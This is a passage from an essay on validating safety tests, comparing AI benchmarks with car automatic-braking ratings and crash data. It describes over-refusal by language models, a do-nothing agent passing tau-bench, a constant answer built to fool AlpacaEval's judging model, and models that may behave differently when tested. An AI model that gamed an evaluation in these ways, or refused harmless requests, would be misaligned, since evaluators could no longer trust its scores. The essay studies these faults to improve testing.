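Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that better tests cannot solve the wider problem, because AI tests influence the models they measure. Developers compete for high scores and use benchmark results to guide training, and models can adapt to a test without anyone telling them to. In their view, a new test therefore starts to lose its value as soon as its scores matter. They accept that harder questions and secret test sets help, but compare these fixes to patching a fault that the system will keep producing.

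They propose that regulators and testing bodies regularly examine their own tests. Warning signs would include scores that rise while results in real use do not, and a test on which all the leading models score about the same. Each test would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. They also want several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score, which can hide a loss on one measure behind a gain on another.

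They go too far when they write that models learn from a test while taking it and improve immediately. An ordinary model does not change during a test, and its developer has to retrain it before it can learn from the result. Testers therefore have some protection if they keep their questions secret. But the history of XSTest fits their main claim. The test revealed large differences between models in 2023, and it now separates the leading ones by only a few percentage points.

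Still, a test that can no longer rank good models may be able to catch a bad one. Suppose a tester takes the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and subtracts the percentage of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that answers everything. In the earlier example, model A scores 94 and model B scores 89, so A ranks higher even though B refuses more harmful requests. A developer can't raise this score by increasing both refusal rates equally.

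The subtraction gives both errors the same weight, which would be wrong for requests about deadly viruses. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers decide how much each error matters. The harmless questions also have to be new, since a model that had memorised XSTest could answer its 250 harmless questions and refuse everything else that sounded alarming.

Gasser and colleagues recommend using measures that constrain each other. Pairing harmful and harmless requests is a simple way to do this, so their argument gives no reason to avoid it. They are right that a paired test won't catch an agent that alters its score or a model that behaves differently when tested. But over-refusal is a narrower fault, and a tester can expose it with a few hundred fresh, harmless questions.

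## How to test the test before relying on it

To find out whether a braking test measures safety, someone has to experiment on the test itself, for instance by entering a car that should fail. Repeating the test isn't enough, because a car that passes by braking too readily will keep passing. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s, and much of their method also works for cars.

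### Construct validity in psychology

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who uses a test to predict which trainees will finish a course can later compare the scores with who finished. A teacher can show that a spelling test contains a fair sample of the words pupils should know. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered qualities such as anxiety, for which neither check is good enough. They proposed that a tester work out what else should be true if the test measures the quality, and then find out whether it is.

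In their example, students who score higher on a test tend to have sweatier palms after hearing that they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0.50). That fits the idea that the test measures anxiety, but ambitious students might sweat too. If the test measured ambition, its scores should also be related to social class and career plans. They aren't, but they are related to other students' ratings of how tense each person is. Anxiety is then the better explanation, partly because the tester looked for these signs of ambition and didn't find them.

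A high braking score may reflect a low threshold for braking rather than skill. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar fault in a test of how well students interpret data. The scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was. Similarly, a car that brakes readily will score well on a test where braking is always right, whether or not it can tell when braking is needed.

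Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, pointed out that every score depends partly on the method of measurement. In one study they discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's character. The ratings for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably rating how much they liked each other.

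Campbell and Fiske wanted a test to agree with very different ways of measuring the same quality, and not to agree too closely with tests of other qualities. A braking test would have good evidence of validity if the cars that did well on the track also did well at telling danger from harmless traffic in recordings of real driving.

A tester could also count how often each car model brakes in harmless situations. If the models with the best crash scores brake most often in those situations, the score mainly measures how readily a car brakes, much as OR-Bench's harmful prompts mostly measured how readily language models refused.

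Cronbach and Meehl advised testers to state how well a test measures a quality, rather than declare the test valid or invalid. This advice suits braking tests because a score may separate terrible systems from decent ones but be a poor guide to which of two good systems is safer.

### What the designers of AI tests leave out

Designers of AI tests often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 53% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete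 real-world tasks.

The review recommends that test designers define the quality they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, and explain the limits of any questions they reuse. It also recommends that they check whether models have already seen the questions, report uncertainty, study models' errors, and justify the claim that the test measures the intended quality.

It is hard to make a test measure only what it is meant to measure. In their review, Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems used to measure reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still lose marks through bad arithmetic, so they suggest accepting an expression such as 12 × 37 as the answer and having the scoring program calculate the result. Braking scores similarly depend on tyres and brakes as well as software, which is fine for rating the whole car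 but a problem for comparing sensors.

The review's figures describe what researchers wrote, so a benchmark whose designers never discussed validity may still be a good one. Most articles had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same articles, they agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

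### Entering cars that should fail

One way to check a test is to enter a system that everyone agrees is bad. If it scores well, the test has a fault. A tester can often work out the score from the rules without building the system. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematical analysis of this kind, which showed that scores on certain empathy tests depended partly on how the test-taker saw people in general, so a high score was not evidence of insight into a particular person.

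The table applies this to three invented cars under the American rules described earlier. One never brakes, one brakes hard for any object within 50 metres, and one does the same but ignores flat steel.

| Invented car | NHTSA's tick for AEB | NHTSA's two ticks for pedestrian braking | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | Fails | Fails both | Fails |
| Brakes for any object | Fails at the steel plate | Earns both | Fails at the plate and between the parked cars |
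| Brakes for anything but flat steel | Earns it | Earns both | Fails between the parked cars |

Nobody could drive the second or third car through a town, yet both pass both pedestrian tests. The third car fails only one track test in the table, the gap between two parked cars. Working this out from the rules took a few minutes, and a testing programme could do the same before publishing its rules.

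#### An agent that does nothing

AI researchers have run the same check with agents. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the company's database is unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent should have to look up the ticket and tell the customer that the change is impossible, but the scoring did not check for either.

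The do-nothing agent succeeds by never acting, the opposite of the car that always brakes. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks in all. Seven had faulty tasks, which an agent might pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded.

Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The company that created the benchmark has since corrected tasks and tightened the scoring, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*.

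#### A constant answer that won

Testers also have to consider which bad systems to try. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares a new model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered programs that gave the same answer to every instruction. An answer that was just a persuasive claim to be good won less than 1% of the comparisons, so the benchmark seemed sound.

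The researchers then wrote a constant answer designed to confuse the judging model, without using the benchmark's instructions. Its win rate was 86.5% after an adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. A test can therefore reject a carelessly chosen bad system but still pass one designed to beat it. A braking test has no judging model to confuse, but a tester should still include the bad cars that a maker might profit from building, such as the one that ignores only flat steel.

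#### Two faults at once

Running a bad system can also reveal more than one fault in a test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8, and the models Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5.

The software around each model was doing the difficult steps, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. The scoring program checked the form of the answer but not its content, so made-up records scored as well as correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues had the models do the difficult steps and corrected the scoring, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change separated the models' scores on its own.

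A braking programme could make the same mistake while trying to improve. Adding harmless runs won't change the ranking of the cars if the programme takes away no points for braking in them, or if every car passes them. NHTSA's steel plate test comes close to the second case for cars with cameras, none of which had failed it.

#### Entering a car that should pass

Testing a system known to be good can expose the opposite fault, which is marking down systems that should do well. In OSWorld, a test of how well agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed since the designers wrote them. Zhu and colleagues found that these broken tasks lowered a leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points.

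To check a braking test, the laboratory could use a car driven by a robot that received the dummy's exact position from the track's instruments and braked just in time. That car should get full marks, and if it doesn't, the test penalises something other than failing to avoid a collision. In one part of Euro NCAP's procedure, a car approaching a pedestrian or cyclist travelling along the road earns points for warning the driver at least 1.7 seconds before impact. The robot's car would get no points there unless it also warned that early. The minimum is reasonable because drivers need time to react, but there is no maximum, so a car that warned much too soon would also get full marks.

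#### Lowering the threshold in steps

A car that brakes for everything is easy to catch, but a test that catches it would still pass car B from the earlier example, which brakes falsely once every 5,000 km. To check for this, an engineer can take one system, lower its braking threshold in steps and score each version. Simulation would make this cheap, and Euro NCAP already accepts simulations as predictions of how a car will perform. The test can detect oversensitivity if the score rises at first and then falls, but not if it only rises. A simulation's accuracy depends on its model of the sensors, so the engineer should also run a few of the versions on a real track.

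### Matched pairs

The score will fall when the threshold is too low only if the test includes harmless runs that resemble the dangerous ones. The best way to get these is to pair runs that differ only in what should matter. For example, the same pedestrian walks to the kerb at the same speed in both runs, then steps out in one and stops in the other. The car, road, clothing and light are identical, so a car that brakes in only one run must be responding to the difference in movement.

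Other pairs follow from the carmakers' objections to FMVSS 127. In one, a stationary car could be in the lane on a bend, or just outside the bend where the lane turns away from it. In another, the driver ahead could brake hard or briefly touch the brake pedal.

#### A scoring rule for pairs

The simplest rule gives a car a point only if it gets both runs of a pair right, braking for the pedestrian who steps out and not for the one who stops. A car that always brakes or never brakes scores zero, but a car that brakes at random half the time will, on average, get both runs right in a quarter of the pairs.

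A small change fixes this. The car gains a point if it brakes only for the pedestrian who steps out, loses a point if it brakes only for the one who stops, and gets zero if it does the same in both runs. If the car brakes in a share *d* of the dangerous runs and a share *f* of the harmless ones, its average score is *d* − *f*, the same subtraction as in the earlier example of refusals. A car that brakes at random now also averages zero.

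To give the two errors different weights, a programme can instead subtract *w* × *f*, where *w* is the weight of a needless stop. Suppose drivers meet 10,000 harmless situations of this kind for each dangerous one, and one false activation in 500 causes a crash as bad as the one braking prevents. Braking in all 10,000 would cause 20 crashes for each one prevented, so *w* is 20.

The table uses the invented danger scores from the earlier example of the detection curve, with results out of 100.

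| Threshold | Dangerous runs only | Pairs, equal weight | Pairs, *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 69 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 93 | 87 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 69 | −518 |
| Always brakes | 100 | 0 | −1,900 |

If the test uses only dangerous runs, the car that always brakes comes first. With equal weights, the best threshold in the table is 1.5, and with a weight of 20 it is 2.5. Pairs therefore remove the reward for braking at everything, but they alone can't determine how sensitive a car should be. That depends on *w*, which comes from road data and a judgment about how much each kind of crash matters.

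A weight of 20 is probably too high for the pedestrian pair, because the weight should count only situations as confusing as the test. Drivers pass thousands of people on the pavement for each one who steps in front of them, but most of those people aren't walking straight towards the kerb. The weight shouldn't go below 1, though, because a car that always brakes would then get a positive score.

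#### Giving the car time to tell the difference

A pair of test runs is fair only if the runs differ before the car has to act. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide passes one metre from the kerb at 60 km/h, and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h would be hit by the middle of its front. The pedestrian leaves the kerb 1.37 seconds before impact. With hard braking and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car must decide at least 1.23 seconds before impact, so it has 0.14 seconds to detect whether the pedestrian has stopped. Few systems could do that reliably. At 40 km/h it has 0.45 seconds, which is difficult but more reasonable.

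Real pedestrians also give clues that they are about to stop, such as slowing down or turning their heads. A dummy that moves at a steady speed to the kerb and then stops gives none, which makes the harmless run harder to judge than most real encounters. The designer could have the dummy slow down over the last metre, but a carmaker might then tune its software to that way of stopping.

The programme also has to decide what counts as braking. One option is the 0.25 g limit in FMVSS 127. Another is a deduction that grows with the speed lost, which would penalise a car less for slowing gently while it waits for better evidence, as *Vision Zero* recommends.

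Testing in pairs doubles the number of runs and can still miss rare errors. A car that brakes needlessly in 6.7% of harmless runs has a 25% chance of completing 20 of them without a mistake. A programme that ranks cars on 20 pairs should therefore publish a margin of error, as Bean and colleagues recommend for AI benchmarks.

### Changing details that should not matter

A tester can also change details that shouldn't affect the result and check that it stays the same. If a car stops for a pedestrian on an empty track but not when traffic cones are by the road, its score on the empty track is a poor guide to how it will do on a street.

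Palao and colleagues report that Euro NCAP tried this on four cars. In one set of runs, an adult pedestrian dummy crossed from the far side of the road. The testers added speed bumps, a row of cones, a parked car or a cyclist who hid part of the dummy. They dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, or put a second pedestrian beside it. They also made the test car weave by about 0.2 or 0.4 metres. In runs towards a stationary car, they turned the target by 45, 135 or 180 degrees.

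Some cars that scored well in the ordinary test braked much less when the testers added cones beside the car's path or a parked car on the near side. Small changes in the target's angle had disproportionately large effects on certain cars. But the biggest losses more often came from changes in how the target moved, such as its speed, direction or starting point. Palao and colleagues describe the work as early and qualitative, and a sample of four cars is too small to show how common the problem is.

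A car may reasonably do a little worse when a cyclist partly hides the pedestrian, because the pedestrian is harder to see. Cones that hide nothing shouldn't make a difference. A tester should decide beforehand which changes make the task harder and how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or it will be too easy to explain away a bad result.

Cronbach and Meehl apply a similar idea to coaching. A test is still a good measure if coaching makes a pupil better at school as well as at the test, but a poor one if coaching improves only the test result. A programme could check for this whenever a maker updates its software. If a car's score rises from 80% to 95% on the published runs but only from 78% to 79% on unpublished variations, the update has mostly fitted the car to the published runs. Bean and colleagues report a similar sign with GSM8K, where models did significantly worse on new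 questions of the same kind, probably because they had already seen the originals.

#### Euro NCAP's variations in 2026

Euro NCAP turned part of this research into rules. For each type of collision, it picks one variation at random from those whose results the carmaker has predicted. The target may start closer, move at a different speed, brake differently or face another way. In another variation, a person takes over the steering from the robot four seconds before impact and drives in a relaxed way without watching the target.

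If the car does worse than it should with the variation, the laboratory repeats the run without it, and the car fails that variation for that type of collision. A car that fails the same variation in two types of collision with the same kind of road user, such as cyclists, fails it for all types of collision with that kind of road user.

In many cases Euro NCAP doesn't require evidence for a maker's predictions, and relies on random checks to discourage false claims. Suppose one type of collision has 30 combinations of speed and impact point, the maker has overstated the car's performance in three of them, and the laboratory tests three at random. The laboratory has a 28% chance of finding at least one false claim. If the maker does the same in ten types of collision, the chance rises to 96%. Random checks are good at catching a maker that exaggerates across many types of collision, but they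 will often miss exaggeration confined to one.

Euro NCAP doesn't routinely test the effects of clothing, roadside clutter, weather or glare on the track. Instead, the maker supplies data from real driving to show that its system still works. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the programme "not fully independent" in these areas, and describe the arrangement as temporary. The gap is significant because cones and parked cars were among the changes that affected some of the four cars most. Euro NCAP can ask for a track test with clutter, and doing so at random would make the makers' evidence more credible.

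Tests of head-on collisions have a similar gap. The laboratory doesn't normally run them, because they could damage equipment or hurt someone, so the maker supplies simulations or results from its own track. For these collisions, Euro NCAP also requires a dossier on false positives, so the maker provides the evidence both that the car brakes hard enough and that it doesn't brake too often.

#### The middle of a range and the other side of a car

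Testers should include conditions from the middle of the range, preferably chosen at random, as well as the easiest and hardest ones. NHTSA found cars that did well at both ends of a range but not in the middle. This could happen if, for example, the software changes from one set of rules to another partway through the range.

The passenger-side crash tests described earlier, which IIHS ran in 2016, are the clearest example of changing a detail that shouldn't matter. IIHS found the weak side of those cars just by running a mirror image of its own test, which makers had not prepared for. It began rating passenger-side protection the following year. That closed the gap, but once the mirror-image test was published, makers could prepare for it too, so a programme has to keep finding new variations.

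Varying a test doesn't help if the product can still recognise it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. A braking test can't use real pedestrians, but it can remove some of the signs that a test is under way. Euro NCAP's variation with a human driver does this slightly, because the car no longer follows a robot's perfectly straight path. There is no evidence that any car detects a braking test.

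### Why a harder crash test needs harmless runs too

More varied crash runs don't discourage a low braking threshold, and may even encourage one when a variation gives the car less time. In one of Euro NCAP's variations, the pedestrian moves at 8 km/h instead of the usual 5 km/h. If a car travelling at 60 km/h has to decide 1.23 seconds before impact, the slower pedestrian is 1.7 metres from the point of impact at that moment, and the faster one is 2.7 metres away. To avoid the faster pedestrian, the car has to react to people a metre further from its path, many of whom will stop.

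Euro NCAP has limited this pressure. When the pedestrian is faster, the car only has to avoid red, the worst colour rating, so at a test speed of 60 km/h it may still hit the dummy at up to 30 km/h. It can wait to react until about 0.99 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is 2.2 metres away. When the pedestrian is slower, the car must do as well as in the standard test. This is a sensible way to vary the difficulty, but the car still has to react to people half a metre further away than in the standard test, and the tests don't check how it responds to pedestrians who stop.

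A maker could meet the requirement by lowering the threshold, although nobody has measured whether makers do. The remedy is to pair each variation with a harmless version. The faster pedestrian could stop at the kerb, the cones could stand beside an empty road, and the turned car could be parked just outside the lane. Euro NCAP's procedure already calls for about 130 verification runs on a car whose maker claims points for every type of frontal collision. One harmless run for each type that the laboratory tests on the track would add 25 runs, or about a fifth.

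## Comparing ratings with crashes on the road

Many studies have found that cars with AEB crash less than cars without it. That is good evidence for the technology, but it doesn't test the ratings. Testing a rating requires comparing cars that all have AEB to see whether those with better scores crash less, and few researchers have tried this.

### What AEB does for crash rates

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The Department of Transportation pays for the work, and MITRE, a private non-profit organisation, holds and analyses the data, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

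In *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), PARTS matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles to police reports of crashes in 16 states. It estimated that AEB prevents 49% of crashes in which a car rear-ends another vehicle (95% confidence interval 48 to 50%).

The benefit seems to be larger for serious crashes. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) puts the reduction at 55% for rear-end crashes with a moderate or worse injury. This makes sense because AEB also slows cars it can't stop in time. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a similar 57% reduction in injury crashes, from a study of General Motors vehicles by the company and the University of Michigan.

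Carmakers took part in all three studies. But IIHS, which insurers fund, also says that AEB prevents as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes, so the result doesn't depend on who counts the crashes.

The evidence on pedestrians is less settled. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, while PARTS found a reduction of only 9%, with an interval of 3 to 14%. PARTS also counted crashes with cyclists and scooter riders, whom some systems may not recognise. Its unadjusted counts show a fall of about 26%, but adjusting for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles removes nearly two-thirds of it. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on how researchers allow for these differences.

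### Allowing for mileage and drivers

A car that covers twice the distance has roughly twice as many chances to crash. PARTS usually has no mileage figures, so it instead counts how often other drivers run into the back of the car. The struck car's AEB should have little effect on these crashes, so their number gives a rough idea of how much driving the cars do in traffic. Researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

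In the 49% study, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, an apparent reduction of 58%.

PARTS then adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, distraction, weather, light, speed limit, model year and other influences, which lowered the estimate to 49%. Model year is the hardest to adjust for because newer cars crash less even without AEB, and by 2020 few new cars lacked it. So PARTS measured the trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019 and assumed that it continued. Its estimate that AEB improved from preventing 46% of crashes in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models relies partly on that assumption.

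Quasi-induced exposure overstates the benefit of AEB if some cars brake without cause. Suppose AEB prevents 40% of the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead, but its needless braking causes 20% more crashes in which the car is hit from behind. The method counts those extra crashes as a sign of more driving, so it divides 0.6 by 1.2 and gives a reduction of 50% instead of 40%.

PARTS checked the method against real mileage in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings, from dealers or the vehicles' own data connections, for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups from model years 2018 to 2023. The rates below come from the study's counts of crashes and miles. The last column adjusts for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet.

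| Police-reported crashes per million km | With AEB | Without AEB | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the vehicle ahead | 0.057 | 0.137 | 50% |
| Another vehicle runs into the car from behind | 0.24 | 0.28 | 6% |

Quasi-induced exposure gave 48% instead of 50% on the same vehicles, so it worked well as a substitute. The interval for the 6% is 1 to 10%, or −3 to 14% when the analysis treats each vehicle separately. Either way, there is no sign of the 20% increase in being hit from behind that Cicchino found in much older cars. But the mileage data did not include drivers' ages or sex, and people who chose AEB may have driven more smoothly.

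These rates also limit how many crashes false activations could be causing in the average car. The invented car B in the earlier example had 0.40 crashes per million kilometres from false activations alone. Real cars with AEB were hit from behind only 0.24 times per million kilometres, for all reasons combined. If false activations caused a tenth of those crashes, and the cars braked falsely as often as car B, once every 5,000 km, then about one false activation in 8,300 led to a crash that police recorded, compared with the one in 500 assumed in the example. However, a bad model may not show up in an average, and many light crashes are never reported to the police.

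### Whether better scores go with fewer crashes

PARTS also compared AEB scores with crashes for 2018 to 2023 models tested under NHTSA's older, easier rating rules. Carmakers run these tests themselves, and NHTSA repeats some of them.

In one test, a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) approaches another moving at 20 mph (32 km/h). The faster car must slow by a set amount without the driver's help, but it may touch the target. PARTS divided the models into those that avoided contact in all or nearly all runs, those that slowed enough but touched the target, and those that failed. AEB prevented a smaller share of real crashes in the models that failed than in equipped cars as a whole. PARTS found the same for the test in which the car adds to the driver's braking.

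This is some evidence that the old tests could identify weak systems. However, models with no test results did better than average. PARTS advises caution about that group, because some tests were still pending and it is unclear why other results are missing. But if cars without a score do better than average, buyers can't learn very much from the score.

PARTS draws no conclusion about whether the models that avoided contact did better on the road than those that touched the target. That comparison would help a buyer choosing between two cars that both met the criteria.

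It is also unclear whether braking software explains the difference. AEB prevented fewer crashes in full-size pickups than in other vehicles, and PARTS analysed test results and vehicle types separately. If pickups failed the tests more often, the failing group would look worse partly because of the pickups' weight or how people use them.

Even if scores closely matched these crash estimates, the cars could still be oversensitive, because quasi-induced exposure makes a car look safer when it is hit from behind more often.

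Insurers' records could provide a separate check because they include many crashes that police never see. IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) mentions an analysis of insurance claims that found large benefits from pedestrian braking. That analysis also looked at the benefit of having the system, not of having a better-rated one.

#### The record of crash-protection ratings

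Researchers have had more success linking crash-protection ratings to injuries and deaths on the road. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared Euro NCAP's stars with injuries in Swedish collisions between two cars. People in cars with three or four stars had about 30% less risk of serious or fatal injury than people in cars with two stars or no rating, but there was no clear difference in minor injuries. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor.

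Crash protection is easier to check than crash prevention. When two cars collide, researchers can compare the injuries in each, regardless of how far either car had driven that year. When automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents a crash, there is no police report, so researchers have to infer prevented crashes from a lower crash rate, which also depends on mileage, traffic and the driver.

A car also can't easily earn more stars for protection by causing more crashes. The success of protection ratings therefore gives us reason to expect that a good braking test is possible, but it isn't evidence that the present ones work.

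#### Large gains on the track and small ones on the road

Scores have also risen faster than AEB's measured benefit on the road. In *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), the motorists' association AAA tested three mid-sized SUVs from 2017 or 2018 and the 2024 versions of the same models. The older cars avoided a stationary target in 51% of runs at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), and the newer ones avoided it every time. PARTS's estimate of AEB's benefit on the road rose only from 46% to 52% over roughly the same period.

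Much of the gap probably comes from crashes that the track doesn't reproduce, although three models can't represent every car on sale and the two studies cover slightly different years. PARTS found that AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes on wet roads, on bends, at junctions and in the dark, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. Speed also matters, since no car in AAA's tests avoided the target at 55 mph (89 km/h).

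### How crash data led to a night test

IIHS has used crash data to find and correct a fault in one of its tests. Jessica Cicchino reported the 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022). She studied models on which pedestrian braking was optional and compared crash rates per insured year for cars with and without it. She also used a version of the quasi-induced exposure method.

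Cicchino found that on unlit roads at night, cars with the system hit pedestrians as often as cars without it. IIHS rated pedestrian braking only in daylight, so its test could not have revealed this. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. In March 2022, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, petitioned federal regulators to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark.

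IIHS also added its own night test. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that 12 vehicles in the first group earned only a basic rating or no credit. Eight of those 12 had one of the top two ratings in daylight, so the daylight rating would not have warned buyers about their night performance.

Once the fault was known, researchers could look for its causes on a track. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy at 40 km/h, changing the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Police reports rarely contain enough detail to separate the effects of factors like these.

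PARTS did not find that pedestrian braking worked worse in the dark, but its study included only 4,168 relevant crashes of cars with the system and used a cautious statistical rule that can miss real differences. It had far more data on rear-end crashes, and there it did find that braking worked worse in the dark. The next step is to check whether cars with good night scores hit fewer pedestrians at night.

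The night test is a good example of how to correct a rating, but the method that led to it would not detect oversensitivity. Cicchino counted crashes with pedestrians, which can reveal failures to brake. A car that brakes for shadows on an unlit road would look no worse in her data, and it would lose no points in a night test that has a dummy in every run.

### Obstacles to comparing scores with crashes

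Cars soon reach the top of a test's scale, and once they all have the same score, researchers can't use it to explain why some crash more than others. From 2013 to 2022, IIHS drove cars at a stationary target at 20 and 40 km/h. It ended these trials because every vehicle it tested was earning the top rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention*.

IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2024) estimates that the old test's two scenarios matched less than 3% of the police-reported front-to-rear crashes that AEB might affect. Since AEB prevents about half of such crashes, it clearly works well outside the test, which counts against the idea that makers tuned their systems only for the score.

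The replacement test uses speeds of 50, 60 and 70 km/h and adds a motorcycle and a large truck as targets. IIHS (2024) reported that only one of the first ten small SUVs tested earned a good rating. The wide range of results lets researchers compare the crash records of cars with different ratings, but perhaps only for a few years before most cars pass again.

Careful drivers may also choose better-rated cars. Quasi-induced exposure doesn't remove this problem, because careful drivers run into fewer vehicles but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. They would have fewer crashes for the same apparent amount of driving, and the analysis would attribute the difference to the car. Adjusting for age and sex helps, but it can't distinguish a careful 40-year-old from a careless one.

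Software updates also complicate the comparison, because a score applies to the version the laboratory tested and an update can change how a car brakes years later. Honda's did so in 2026 for cars built as early as the 2017 model year. PARTS's records list the equipment a car had when it left the factory, but not whether AEB was on at the time of the crash.

Crash data also arrive late. The January 2025 PARTS report used crashes up to September 2023, when the newest cars in it had been on the road for little more than a year. By the time enough crashes have occurred to check a car's rating, dealers may no longer sell that car.

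New cars without AEB are disappearing. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) reports that ten of the 14 features it tracked were on more than half of 2023 models. As cars without AEB become rarer, the benefit of having it at all gets harder to measure, but researchers can still compare scores because that requires only cars that have AEB.

PARTS's rules may be the hardest obstacle to remove. It includes a type of vehicle in its results only if at least three makers sell one, so that nobody can identify a company. Each member has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous. So although PARTS has the best data, it can't publish a ranking of models unless every carmaker consents. These rules are probably also why the carmakers share their data.

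### From 10 to 56% in one model year

In the newer IIHS results, the share of vehicles that avoided the stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% to 56%. NHTSA cited this rise as evidence that carmakers could meet FMVSS 127. It doesn't show whether the 2024 models also crash less than the 2023 ones, so these results are a good opportunity to compare scores with crashes.

To check whether better test results go with fewer crashes, a researcher could compare how often 2023 and 2024 models run into the vehicle ahead during their first two years on the road. Newer cars usually crash less for other reasons, so the researcher should separate the models that began to avoid the target in 2024 from those whose results stayed the same. If crashes fell by 12% in the improved models and 2% in the others, the better test result would be associated with a fall of about 10%.

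A fall of that size would be substantial. PARTS's estimate of the share of crashes that AEB prevents rose from 46 to 52% over about six model years, so the crashes it failed to prevent fell from 54 to 48 in every 100, or by 11%. If the jump in track results brought no more than the usual yearly improvement in crash prevention, the 70 km/h test would be a weak guide to safety on the road.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in crashes into other vehicles, the researcher would need about 1,500 such crashes among the older cars. At the rate in PARTS's mileage study, a car with AEB has one about every 17.6 million km, so each group would have to drive about 26 billion km. That is 1.3 million cars driving 20,000 km each for a year. Few models sell in such numbers, so the researcher would have to combine several models or wait a few years.

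### A study that could detect oversensitivity

Fewer crashes with the vehicle ahead among higher-rated cars would show that the test measures something useful, but those cars could still be oversensitive. To rule that out, the study would also have to count false activations and crashes in which the cars are hit from behind. It should divide all three counts by kilometres driven instead of using quasi-induced exposure, which hides the crashes that oversensitivity would cause.

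The table sets out what a researcher might find when comparing cars with higher scores to cars with lower ones.

| Likely reason for the higher score | Crashes with the vehicle ahead | Crashes from behind | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors or software | Fewer | No more | No more |
| Lower threshold that improves safety | Fewer | Slightly more | More |
| Oversensitivity | Fewer | Enough more to outweigh the gain | More |
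| Tuning to the test alone | No change | No change | No change |

A lower threshold can produce the same pattern whether or not it is worthwhile, so the researcher must measure the size of each change. In PARTS's mileage study, cars with AEB were hit from behind 4.2 times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. If all crashes count equally, a rise of only 2.4% in crashes from behind therefore cancels a 10% fall in crashes with the vehicle ahead.

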